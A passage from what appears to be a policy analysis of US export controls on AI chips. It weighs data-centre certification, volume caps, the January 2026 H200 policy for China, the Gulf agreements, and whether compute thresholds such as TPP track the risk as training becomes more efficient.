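| Apply general cybersecurity controls | NIST 800-53 and FedRAMP High | Protecting models and customers' data |
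| Secure the building | Defense Department building criteria | Both |
| Vet staff and watch for insider threats | BIS's own text and a CISA guide | Both |
| Check owners for ties to arms-embargoed countries | The manual for contractors with classified access | Both |
| Account for the chips at each site | BIS's own text | Preventing diversion |
| Protect chips in transit and at disposal | BIS's own text | Preventing diversion |
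| Prevent seizure of chips | BIS's own text | Preventing diversion |

The rules on model weights required an operator to work out the data rate each connection to the weights needed for its legitimate purpose, and to limit the connection to that rate. If someone could extract the whole model within six months at that rate, the operator had to restrict the connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months takes about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

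The rules aimed at diversion were much less detailed. For example, BIS required only that companies have procedures to "address and prevent" seizure. A company could find hundreds of controls in the NIST catalogue for securing its computers, but almost no guidance on how to prove that its chips were still in the building. The most developed parts of the guidelines therefore did the least to stop an operator from selling its chips. This imbalance is understandable, since American agencies had spent decades protecting information and had much less experience tracking commercial servers in other countries.

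Other candidate standards have the same limitation. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* proposed five security levels, defined by the attackers each is meant to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority. These levels are more useful than a checklist for deciding whether a data centre is safe enough for a particular model, but they assume that whoever holds the model is trying to protect it. A data centre could reach level 5 and still lose its chips if its owner decided to sell them. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its 800-53 catalogue to AI systems, and that work is also mainly about protecting systems and their information.

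Strong cybersecurity does not prevent forbidden remote access either. A Chinese customer who pays for an account and logs in with a valid password is not an intruder, and good encryption would protect that customer's work like anyone else's. The parts of the guidelines that could help were the duties to keep records of use and to watch for prohibited customers. A certificate would need to rely mainly on these duties, the ownership checks and the chip accounts to stop diversion and forbidden rentals. FedRAMP High would be useful alongside these measures but would be a poor substitute for them.

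### What happened to the programme

It is unclear whether any data centre ever received VEU status. BIS expected about ten applications when it opened the programme, a figure taken from a paperwork estimate. The regulations include a public list of approved companies. The October 2024 version in the Federal Register included Chinese subsidiaries of AMD, Applied Materials and Intel, all under the older, general form of the programme. BIS could have added data centres over the next two years, but its announcement of the November 2026 rule does not mention the programme.

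The guidelines were still in the regulations in August 2026, but their status since November is less certain. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), confirms that BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, while Morrison Foerster says only that BIS removed "most" of it. The investment writer Gayed, in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), says in one place that BIS removed the "Data Center VEU framework" and in another that it removed the programme's "cap structure".

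The October 2024 programme came from a separate rule, so BIS could have deleted the January 2025 additions and kept the original. In that case, data centres in Malaysia, Brazil and the other three newly restricted countries would probably be eligible for approval, because eligibility depended on whether a country was subject to the licence requirement. But if BIS removed the whole framework, those data centres have lost this alternative to ordinary licences. In either case, the detailed guidelines are very unlikely to have survived unchanged, because BIS has abolished the legal category for advanced model weights that they relied on.

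The caps were removed, as Microsoft had asked, but they were not replaced with the system of certified data centres it wanted. Morrison Foerster explains that in the five newly restricted countries, qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States do not need the new licence as long as the exporter reports the sale. Gayed gives 1 December 2026 as the first deadline for those reports. Microsoft can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without showing that its data centre meets FedRAMP High, because its headquarters are in the United States. A Malaysian competitor would need a licence even if its data centre were better protected. The remote access rule still requires both companies to know who their customers are.

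### How much can a certificate show?

The best argument for certification is that it covers what a company does with its chips. In 2025 a cloud company could have bought 1,699 H100s under the AI Diffusion Rule's licence-free limit and rented them all to a Chinese company. That is more than twice the computing power that now triggers the licence requirement for remote access, but it would not have counted towards the national cap. According to Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and had confirmed this in 2014. In the November 2026 rule, BIS took positions on the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". An approved data centre would have had to report a customer like this, and the committee could have made refusing the business a condition of approval.

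Certification can also allow larger purchases than a cap would. BIS can let a careful company buy 50,000 chips and refuse 500 to a company with hidden owners. This is an advantage only if the certificate accurately describes the company.

BIS anticipated that a data centre might change owners after passing its assessment. It treated everything in an application as a continuing statement of fact, so a company had to report any important change promptly, even while the committee was still considering its request. Later reports, annual assessments and site visits would provide further chances to catch a problem. BIS has also shown that it is willing to withdraw such status, having removed the Chinese chip factories of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix from the older VEU programme.

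These measures shorten the time that false information can go undetected, but they leave a gap. Under the October 2024 rule, a company could send an accurate inventory in July, sell 2,000 chips in August and have no further inventory due until January. Withdrawing its certified status would stop the next delivery, but would not recover the 2,000 chips. The threat of losing that status would deter a company that expects to keep buying chips for years much more than a shell company that plans to close after one large sale. Certification therefore has to keep such shell companies out at the start, so the checks on ownership and past conduct matter more than the later reports.

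Those checks tend to favour large, established companies. A big American cloud provider that already sells to the US government has security staff, compliance lawyers and experience of FedRAMP assessments. A new company in Indonesia would have to pay for all of this before it had many customers to spread the cost across. Renting space in someone else's secure building would only partly help, because the owner of the chips needed approval too.

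BIS made some allowance for new and small companies. It would accept a "credible plan" for meeting the standards from a company without a track record. The October 2024 programme was voluntary, and companies outside it could still apply for licences as before. The AI Diffusion Rule went further and let small buyers have about 1,700 H100s a year without a certificate. Microsoft's proposal would have made the certificate more important. It praised the standards for keeping chips from companies that did not meet them, but did not explain what a small buyer without a certificate should do once the caps had gone. Strict requirements are reasonable if the certificate is only a faster route to buying chips, but if it is the only route, they could leave whole countries dependent on a few foreign cloud providers. A lighter certificate for small data centres would reduce this problem, but it would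 require a definition of "small", most obviously one based on computing power.

The greatest weakness of certification is that so much of the information comes from the operator. Officials can check some of it against suppliers' records, because exporters have to keep records of what they ship to an approved data centre, and companies that re-export chips to one have to report the quantities to BIS. If those records show 10,000 chips and the data centre reports 8,000, officials know something is wrong. But if the data centre has only 8,000 and reports 10,000, officials have to inspect the site to find out.

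Customers are harder to check, because often only the operator has a complete list of them. An operator could leave one out, or list a company in Singapore without knowing that it belongs to a Chinese group. In some countries, privacy laws might stop the operator from giving BIS the list. The annual outside assessment might not catch such omissions or mistakes, since BIS required the assessor to attest to the NIST security controls, not to the customer list or the chip accounts. To check those, BIS relied on its own power to inspect records and facilities. Microsoft was therefore right to ask for more resources at the Commerce Department, because without enough people to check what operators report, BIS would have to base certification almost entirely on the operators' own paperwork.

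## The case for combining limits, security conditions and negotiated agreements

If officials cannot check every data centre properly, it makes sense to check the largest, because a university that resells 200 chips does far less damage than a cloud company that resells 20,000. A combined system would therefore require more assurance from buyers who place larger orders. Small orders would need a short form, medium orders a data centre open to inspection, and the largest orders an agreement between the buyer's government and the United States.

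This would avoid some of the problems that caps and certificates each cause on their own. The imaginary Brazilian company lost its second order because other Brazilian buyers had bought first. If its obligations depended only on its own size, their purchases would not affect it. Small buyers would also avoid the cost of full certification.

The argument for bringing in governments is that a company can promise only what it controls. It can guard its chips against thieves, but it cannot promise that its own government will not interfere with the chips, that customs officers will stop smugglers, or that a privacy law will let it show BIS a list of customers. A government can make those promises and will still be there when the next generation of chips goes on sale. BIS had already accepted some of this reasoning when it asked host governments for assurances in its October 2024 programme and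 in the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The draft rule of March 2026

By early 2026, Commerce Department officials had drafted a worldwide system of this kind, which Bloomberg and Reuters both described on 5 March. Durán's *US drafts rules requiring American approval for all AI chip exports worldwide* summarised Bloomberg's account, in which licensing would expand from about 40 countries to every country. Drawing on a document they had seen, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that close allies, which the Biden administration had exempted from most restrictions, would also need permission.

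| Size of purchase | Bloomberg's account, from Durán | Reuters' account, from Alper and Nellis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | A fairly simple review | Possibly a licence, with an exemption if the seller monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that stops them from joining a cluster |
| More than 1,000 | Preclearance, with possible disclosure of the business model and US site visits | Assurances between governments for up to 100,000 chips; possible visits by US officials for up to 200,000 |
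| More than 200,000 | Involvement of the host government, strict security commitments and matching investment in American AI | Investment in US data centres or security guarantees |

Bloomberg's figures were for Nvidia's GB300, and the top level applied to chips that one company owned in one country. Under preclearance, a company would need Washington's approval before its supplier could seek a licence, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The analysis compared this to the Validated End User programme and predicted that applicants would have to name the customers renting their computing power.

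In Reuters' account, a company wanting 100,000 chips would already need its government's assurances, whereas in Bloomberg's the host government would have no role until 200,000. This difference matters because the lower threshold would bring many more governments into negotiations. The accounts also differ on whether the largest buyers would have to offer both investment and security or could choose between them. Officials were still debating the draft, so the reporters may have learned of different versions.

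The thresholds were generous by the standards of the AI Diffusion Rule. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, a GB300 has a TPP of roughly 60,000, nearly four times that of an H100. A thousand GB300s equal about 3,800 H100s, more than twice what a middle-group buyer could have bought in a year without a licence. The top threshold is about 760,000 H100-equivalents, over twice the most that BIS would have let a national VEU hold in one country in 2027. Neither account mentions a fixed national cap. The Brazilian company's orders for 10,000 and 8,000 H100s would each have led to preclearance and perhaps a visit.

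Very few companies would have reached the top level. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) compared the threshold with the plans of Nscale, a British company that intends to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GPUs. Nscale plans to spread them over four sites in the United States and Europe, so even this project would probably have stayed below 200,000 in any one foreign country. A company could also deliberately stay below the threshold by building in two countries or placing some of the chips with a partner.

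The software condition for small orders was a sensible answer to the use of shell companies. Ten shell companies could order 1,000 chips each and pass all the chips to one buyer, but if the software worked and stayed in place, the buyer would have ten separate groups of chips instead of a cluster of 10,000. That would make training a large model much harder, but it would do less to stop the buyer from using existing models, which can often run on small groups of chips.

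Fudan objected to the middle level because cloud companies would probably get no chips unless they disclosed their customers, which might lose them those customers' trust. Fudan also argued that American inspections would make foreign data centres look like US "enclaves". Certification causes the same difficulty, but companies could ignore the October 2024 programme and apply for ordinary licences. Under the draft, companies with large orders would have had no such alternative, even in Britain or Japan.

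The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, fifteen days after sending it for review, without giving a reason. Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*, found only a government website notice that the review had ended. An unnamed US official told Freifeld, of Reuters, that "this supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft". A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine AI supremacy with national security. A White House official gave this view some support by telling Axios, in a remark Fudan quotes, that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls".

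Three days after the withdrawal, the department invited American companies to form consortia and propose complete packages of chips, models and applications for sale abroad. The government would choose among the consortia, which gives officials influence over who supplies foreign data centres but does not specify how much assurance a foreign buyer must give.

### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

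The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had meanwhile combined a limit with security conditions for China, a buyer it distrusts. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States, so manufacturers cannot design new ones to fit the limits.

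To get this treatment, the exporter has to make nine certifications, one of which sets the volume limit. The total TPP of a given chip exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the chip's launch to the date of the application. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, Chinese customers could receive 300,000, and this limit would rise with further American sales.

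This cap is unusual because it is tied to American sales instead of any estimate of what is dangerous. BIS said it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The limit is stricter on that aim than it looks, since American companies also buy newer chips that China cannot have, but it can still allow very large sales. Two further certifications protect American buyers by requiring that the exports neither delay any order for use in the United States nor take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.

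The conditions on customers resemble those for a certified facility. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no restricted party will access them remotely. The buyer must describe how it screens its customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, including companies with parent companies there. The buyer needs BIS's approval to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application.

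BIS asked applicants only for a description of physical security. It set no minimum standard for guards, alarms or computer networks, although it can refuse an application if the description is poor. A year earlier, it had required far more of data centres in friendly countries under its guidelines for certified facilities.

BIS was much more exact about testing. Before any shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the exporter stated:

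- The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there, and no company from an arms-embargoed country or Macau may control it.
- It may not own a stake in anyone involved in the sale, or earn anything from the sale beyond its fee.
- It measures TPP, memory speed, the speed of the chip's connections to other chips, and the amount of memory in the package.
- It may test a representative sample, which it chooses itself, instead of every chip.

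BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters who use that laboratory then lose the case-by-case review until they find another.

The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to come to America before they go to China. A direct shipment from Taiwan would still face a presumption of denial. Routing chips through America lets officials stop them there and makes the performance test hard to avoid. But the test covers only the chip, and the H200's performance was never much in doubt. BIS relies on the exporter's word for the buyer's screening and the list of remote users, and the exporter relies largely on the buyer's word. BIS promised to check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but it required an outside assessor only for the chip's performance.

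The China review policy does not seem to have changed since January. BIS revised related rules for the United Arab Emirates in July and for remote access in November, but Morrison Foerster lists no amendment to the policy among the November changes.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so one Chinese company's allowance is twice the total that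 the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of Poland's ordinary licensed buyers over three years.

Reports have already cast doubt on the customer checks. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, describes New Matrix, a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to Wise Road, which the United States has blacklisted. The Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix to assemble servers containing H200s. A company that assembles servers would normally pass them on, so its customers matter as much as its owners. In the same month, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler pressed staff to approve such sales faster. If these reports are right, the written conditions were adequate to catch a buyer like New Matrix, but officials either missed the warning signs or accepted them.

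BIS did not ask the Chinese government for any assurances, so the January rule tests only two parts of the combined approach, the limit and the security conditions. The best evidence on the third part, negotiated agreements, comes from the Gulf.

### Agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The first important arrangement was between two companies. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Biden administration spent months helping to broker the deal. Officials then tried and failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirates, and Microsoft and the Emiratis grew frustrated as they waited for export licences.

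The Trump administration did reach an agreement. President Trump announced AI partnerships during a visit to the Gulf in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the first large sales on 19 November. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That is roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents per company, more than twice the basic cap that the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for a whole country.

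The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) adds only that BIS was "engaging" with the companies about the requirements and would monitor compliance. Outsiders therefore know the number of chips and the names of the buyers, but not which security standard applies, how often the companies must report, who may rent the chips, whether American officials can inspect without notice, or what happens after a breach.

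A few terms have emerged in other ways. Alper and Nellis learned from the March draft that Saudi Arabia had given government-level assurances. Fudan reports that the Emirates agreed to remove Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

The Emirates got much better terms in July 2026. A Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. It does the same for eight American companies and their subsidiaries in the country: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else there still needs a licence. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* warns exporters that G42 and Core42 can receive only AI chips and related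 equipment this way, not the military and space goods that BIS opened to others on the list.

The rule does not limit how many chips G42 may buy, whereas the approval BIS gave eight months earlier was for 35,000. The rule also sets no security standard for the company. The unpublished requirements of November 2025 may still bind G42, but the text does not make clear whether they cover chips bought since. G42 remains subject to controls on forbidden uses and users, which since November 2026 have included the control on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

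BIS did keep some useful leverage over G42 and Core42, because their approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply again. The rule does not define what counts as becoming American. American ownership and management might make a great difference to security, but a change of headquarters would make little if the same people ran the same buildings.

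### Speed, secrecy and unrelated bargaining

Carnegie's worry about limited official capacity applies to negotiations as well as licences. If the United States tried to negotiate with everyone, the State and Commerce Departments would face dozens of deals at once, and Carnegie doubted that they had the staff to judge each side's bargaining strength and write good terms. It expected either a backlog or "lopsided deals" that traded valuable technology for minor trade concessions. The Gulf agreements were slow even with strong support from the president. The first approvals came six months after Trump's visit, and the Emirates received their wider access fourteen months after it.

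The warning is decisive against negotiating every sale, but it has less force if governments negotiate only the largest ones. Under the 200,000-chip threshold that Bloomberg reported, American diplomats might handle a few cases a year, and buyers of that size need years to arrange power and construction anyway. Under the version that Reuters reported, companies seeking up to 100,000 chips needed assurances, which could easily create the queue that Carnegie feared. A single standard text for medium-sized buyers would help, though it would give up some of the flexibility that makes agreements attractive.

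The administration has defended the Gulf agreements as a model. After the March draft leaked, the Commerce Department called the AI Diffusion Rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", praised its "historic Middle East agreements" and said officials were discussing how to formalise that approach. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) also describes the approvals as a valuable regulatory precedent. In July BIS gave more specific reasons for trusting the Emirates. It keeps an export control officer there, works with local authorities against smuggling, and considers the country a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade. These are good reasons, and a cap that treated all middle-group countries alike could not have taken them into account.

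However, a precedent is hard to follow when its terms are unpublished. An Indian company that wanted G42's terms would not know what G42 had agreed to, and most of the public cannot tell whether Humain received the same conditions or easier ones. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed security plan would help an attacker, but that reason does not apply to the frequency of inspections or the penalty for losing chips. BIS published far more demanding details in its 2025 guidelines without apparent harm.

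Secrecy also makes it harder to see what the United States received in return. Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the March draft could reduce diversion and make the largest data centres more secure. But because it covered the whole world, he worried that the administration meant "to use the controls as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". His worry was reasonable, because the draft included matching investment in American data centres, which does nothing to prevent chips from being diverted from foreign ones.

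BIS gave the same mixture of reasons for the July rule. It cited the Emirates' export controls, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the country's help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Carnegie accepted that Washington could legitimately bargain over such things, and it wanted the Gulf states to give up investments in Chinese AI and chip companies. That demand bears directly on diversion. Military help against Iran is evidence of a close alliance, but officials can't use it to determine who rents computing power in Abu Dhabi.

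Critics of the July rule objected particularly to BIS's statement, given without a reason, that it intended to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. According to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the president's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify. The payment does not prove that anyone traded chips for it. A published standard that MGX had visibly met would have done much to answer that suspicion, but there was no such standard.

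The procedure for adding other companies to the Emirati list gives officials little chance to catch such problems. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The time limit addresses the complaint that agreements are slow, but the procedure excludes the Departments of Defense and Energy, which can object to ordinary licences and are among the departments most likely to raise concerns.

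Agreements, like certificates, lose force once the chips have arrived. Washington would keep more bargaining power by approving smaller deliveries, each only after a clean inspection of the one before, than by giving one large approval. The expiry date for G42 preserves some of that power, although the company can buy without a published limit until April 2027.

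## Does the amount of computing power track the risk?

Numerical limits, such as the March draft's threshold of 200,000 chips, make sense only if a buyer with more computing power can do more harm, and if the harm possible with a fixed amount stays roughly the same over time. Critics mostly doubt the second condition. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer chips, so a limit that is strict when BIS publishes it may be loose two years later.

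Whether computing power tracks the risk depends partly on what officials fear. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, they need to know how much computing power it takes to produce or run a model with that ability, and that amount is falling. If they fear that China will overtake the United States, they need to know how much computing power each country has. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has relied on both ideas. In its November 2026 rule, it aimed at "a computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced models, whereas in January it had tied H200 sales in China to H200 sales in America.

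BIS does not treat all computing power as equally dangerous, either. Its November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, even though these systems can also run on thousands of chips.

### What 760 H100s can train

The November rule's threshold for renting computing power to Chinese companies is 12 million TPP, the equivalent of 758 H100s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training of V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, at 2.788 million chip-hours. A customer renting 758 chips could do that much training in 3,678 hours, or about five months.

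DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for China after the first chip controls. It matches the H100's speed at AI arithmetic but has slower connections between chips, so the same number of H100s should do the job at least as fast.

DeepSeek's figures for training V3 pass a simple check, although *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is a sixth of the H800's top 8-bit speed, which is believable.

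The total leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and test runs. A company starting from nothing would need much longer than five months, though one that followed DeepSeek's published methods might not. Nobody needs to train V3 again, because anyone can download it.

Larger models would take far longer on the same chips. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours on H100s and performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. The leading companies rarely publish such figures now, so a comparison with 2026 requires an assumption. The allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule imply that BIS expected the leaders to need clusters of about 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that one of them ran such a cluster for three months.

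| Training run | Chip-hours | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2.79 million | 5 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 30.84 million | 4.6 years |
| Three months on 320,000 H100-equivalents, 2026 | about 700 million | about 105 years |

Spending shows a similar pattern. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. At $2 per chip per hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, 758 H100s would cost about $3.3 million a quarter. Anthropic's spending, which also covers research and serving customers, was about 3,000 times as large.

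A customer just below the threshold is therefore far from the frontier, but it can train a model that would have been among the best open ones two years ago. By running its chips for longer, it can also train a larger one, because TPP measures speed, while training depends on the total amount of computation. A customer that rents 750 H100s for a year gets 6.6 million chip-hours, more than twice what V3 needed. The threshold affects how long training takes but doesn't cap the model's size, and a delay would have to be far longer than five months to amount to a ban.

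### Better results from the same chips

The five-month figure is also out of date, because developers have become more efficient since 2024. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. Scoring 75 per cent on one test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

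If better software explained the whole fall in price, a data centre just below 12 million TPP (758 H100s) could now do work that would have taken 156 million TPP (nearly 10,000 H100s) a year ago. The true effect is probably much smaller, because Roodman and Bye measured the price of running models, which also falls for other reasons. One is competition, since a company can charge extra for a new ability only until its rivals catch up. Another is cheaper chips, which lower the price of 12 million TPP without increasing the work it can do. But cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall, as Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI was falling six times faster than the price of computing power.

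Estimates of how fast the cost of a given ability falls differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of five- to tenfold a year and attributed it to market forces, better hardware and better software. It also cites earlier work by Erol and colleagues, who found a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics test but only a 3.23-fold fall on another. The fall also slows with time. In Roodman and Bye's data, the cost of a newly reached score at first falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later at only 4.7-fold.

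For training, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimated that the computing power needed to develop a given model falls about threefold each year. Two years at that rate would cut the five months needed for a model like V3 to 17 days. Matching an existing model may get easier much faster than this, partly because a company that is catching up can train on a stronger model's answers. The forum post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* gives 60-fold as its highest estimate, and the discussion below it mentions rates of 16- to 26-fold for some levels of ability. Even 16-fold for two years would cut the training time to about 14 hours. That is hard to believe, and the slowdown in Roodman and Bye's prices is a reason to doubt that such rates last. But a threefold rate is enough to make a fixed threshold much weaker within a few years.

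Running a trained model takes even less equipment. Epoch AI also found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier by several measures. Limits on data centres can't stop someone with a gaming computer from using abilities that were at the frontier a year earlier.

### Why TPP and chip counts age differently

How many operations a TPP limit allows also depends on the bit length of the numbers developers use. TPP multiplies operations per second by bit length, so 12 million TPP allows 750,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, twice as many with 8-bit numbers and four times as many with 4-bit numbers, provided the chip supports them.

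TPP therefore doesn't capture the gain when developers learn to use shorter numbers without making the model worse. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8 bits instead of the previously usual 16, which let its chips do up to twice as many operations without changing their TPP.

Newer chips make the comparison less reliable. The GB300's TPP is roughly 60,000 with 4-bit numbers, which give its highest figure, but would be about 40,000 with 8-bit numbers. At the higher figure, twelve million TPP equals about 200 GB300s. These would be a third slower than 758 H100s if both used 8-bit numbers. If the GB300s used 4-bit numbers, they would be twice as fast as the H100s using 8-bit numbers, the shortest format the H100 was built to speed up. Whether the older or newer chips are faster at the same TPP can therefore depend on the customer's software.

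TPP leaves out memory speed, and this omission matters most when chips are serving users. As a model writes, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and its arithmetic circuits are often idle while it waits. Nvidia's H20, another chip for China, has only about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, so it runs models much better than its TPP suggests. Epoch AI found that the industry's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's measure of agent capacity includes memory and the connections between chips. BIS was therefore right to add a memory limit to its January 2026 rule on sales to China. In November, however, it set the remote access threshold in TPP alone, according to Morrison Foerster.

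Counting chips is simpler, but a limit on their number allows more computing power with each new generation. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, equated the AI Diffusion Rule's national cap with "roughly 50,000 high-end AI GPUs", but about 13,000 GB300s provide the same computing power. A country with a cap of 50,000 chips could have had nearly four times as much computing power by waiting for the GB300. Epoch AI reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, rose by about 65 per cent in number but doubled in computing power, so the average chip shipped became about a fifth more powerful in three months.

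### The supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s

The United States had the same trouble with an earlier unit, MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials used it to keep powerful computers from foreign weapons designers. In 1996 the Clinton administration required a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS sold to military buyers, and above 7,000 sold to civilian buyers, in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

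Ordinary computers soon reached these limits. Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 of 1999 as a personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon. The government raised the limits repeatedly, to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. For military buyers, the limit rose 95-fold in six years, slightly more than doubling every year.

A December 2000 report by GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, called MTOPS outdated and found that buyers could get around limits on single machines by linking several weaker ones. In August 2002, GAO examined the increase to 190,000 MTOPS in *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls*. The law required the president to assess how foreign armed forces might use the newly released computers and how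 this would affect national security. GAO found the assessment inadequate. The government had raised the limit mainly because faster computers had become common.

BIS's November threshold responds to the first criticism by adding up computing power across linked data centres, so splitting a cluster between connected buildings does not avoid the limit. The second problem may be coming back. The threshold for the most tightly controlled chips has stayed at 4,800 TPP since October 2023, and Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, already had about 5,300. Still, the government has a better chance of keeping a limit effective than it did in the 1990s, because very few companies can make a leading AI chip, whereas many could build a fast computer then.

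### Who has more chips

Supporters of numerical limits can accept all of this and reasonably reply that better software helps everyone, including the companies with the most chips. If a discovery lets DeepSeek train V3 with a third of the computing power, an American company that learns of it can train a model three times as large on the chips it already owns, so the gap between them remains. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also distinguishes improvements that help at any scale from those that depend on large amounts of computing power, and the second kind widens the gap.

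Chips also help companies make such discoveries. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its models or serving users. This matters for the V3 example, because the 2.79 million chip-hours covered one successful run and not the research that reduced the computing power it needed. DeepSeek's chief executive seemed to agree when he said that money was not the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI calls the growth of computing power "the key to AI progress".

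It is harder to show how much of a lead the extra chips give. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet the best Chinese models were not far behind in March 2026, according to scores in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from a leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points, Alibaba 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424. By the usual formula for such scores, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58 per cent of the time. This is a small lead for such a large difference in equipment, though Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and comparing single answers may hide differences on long and difficult tasks.

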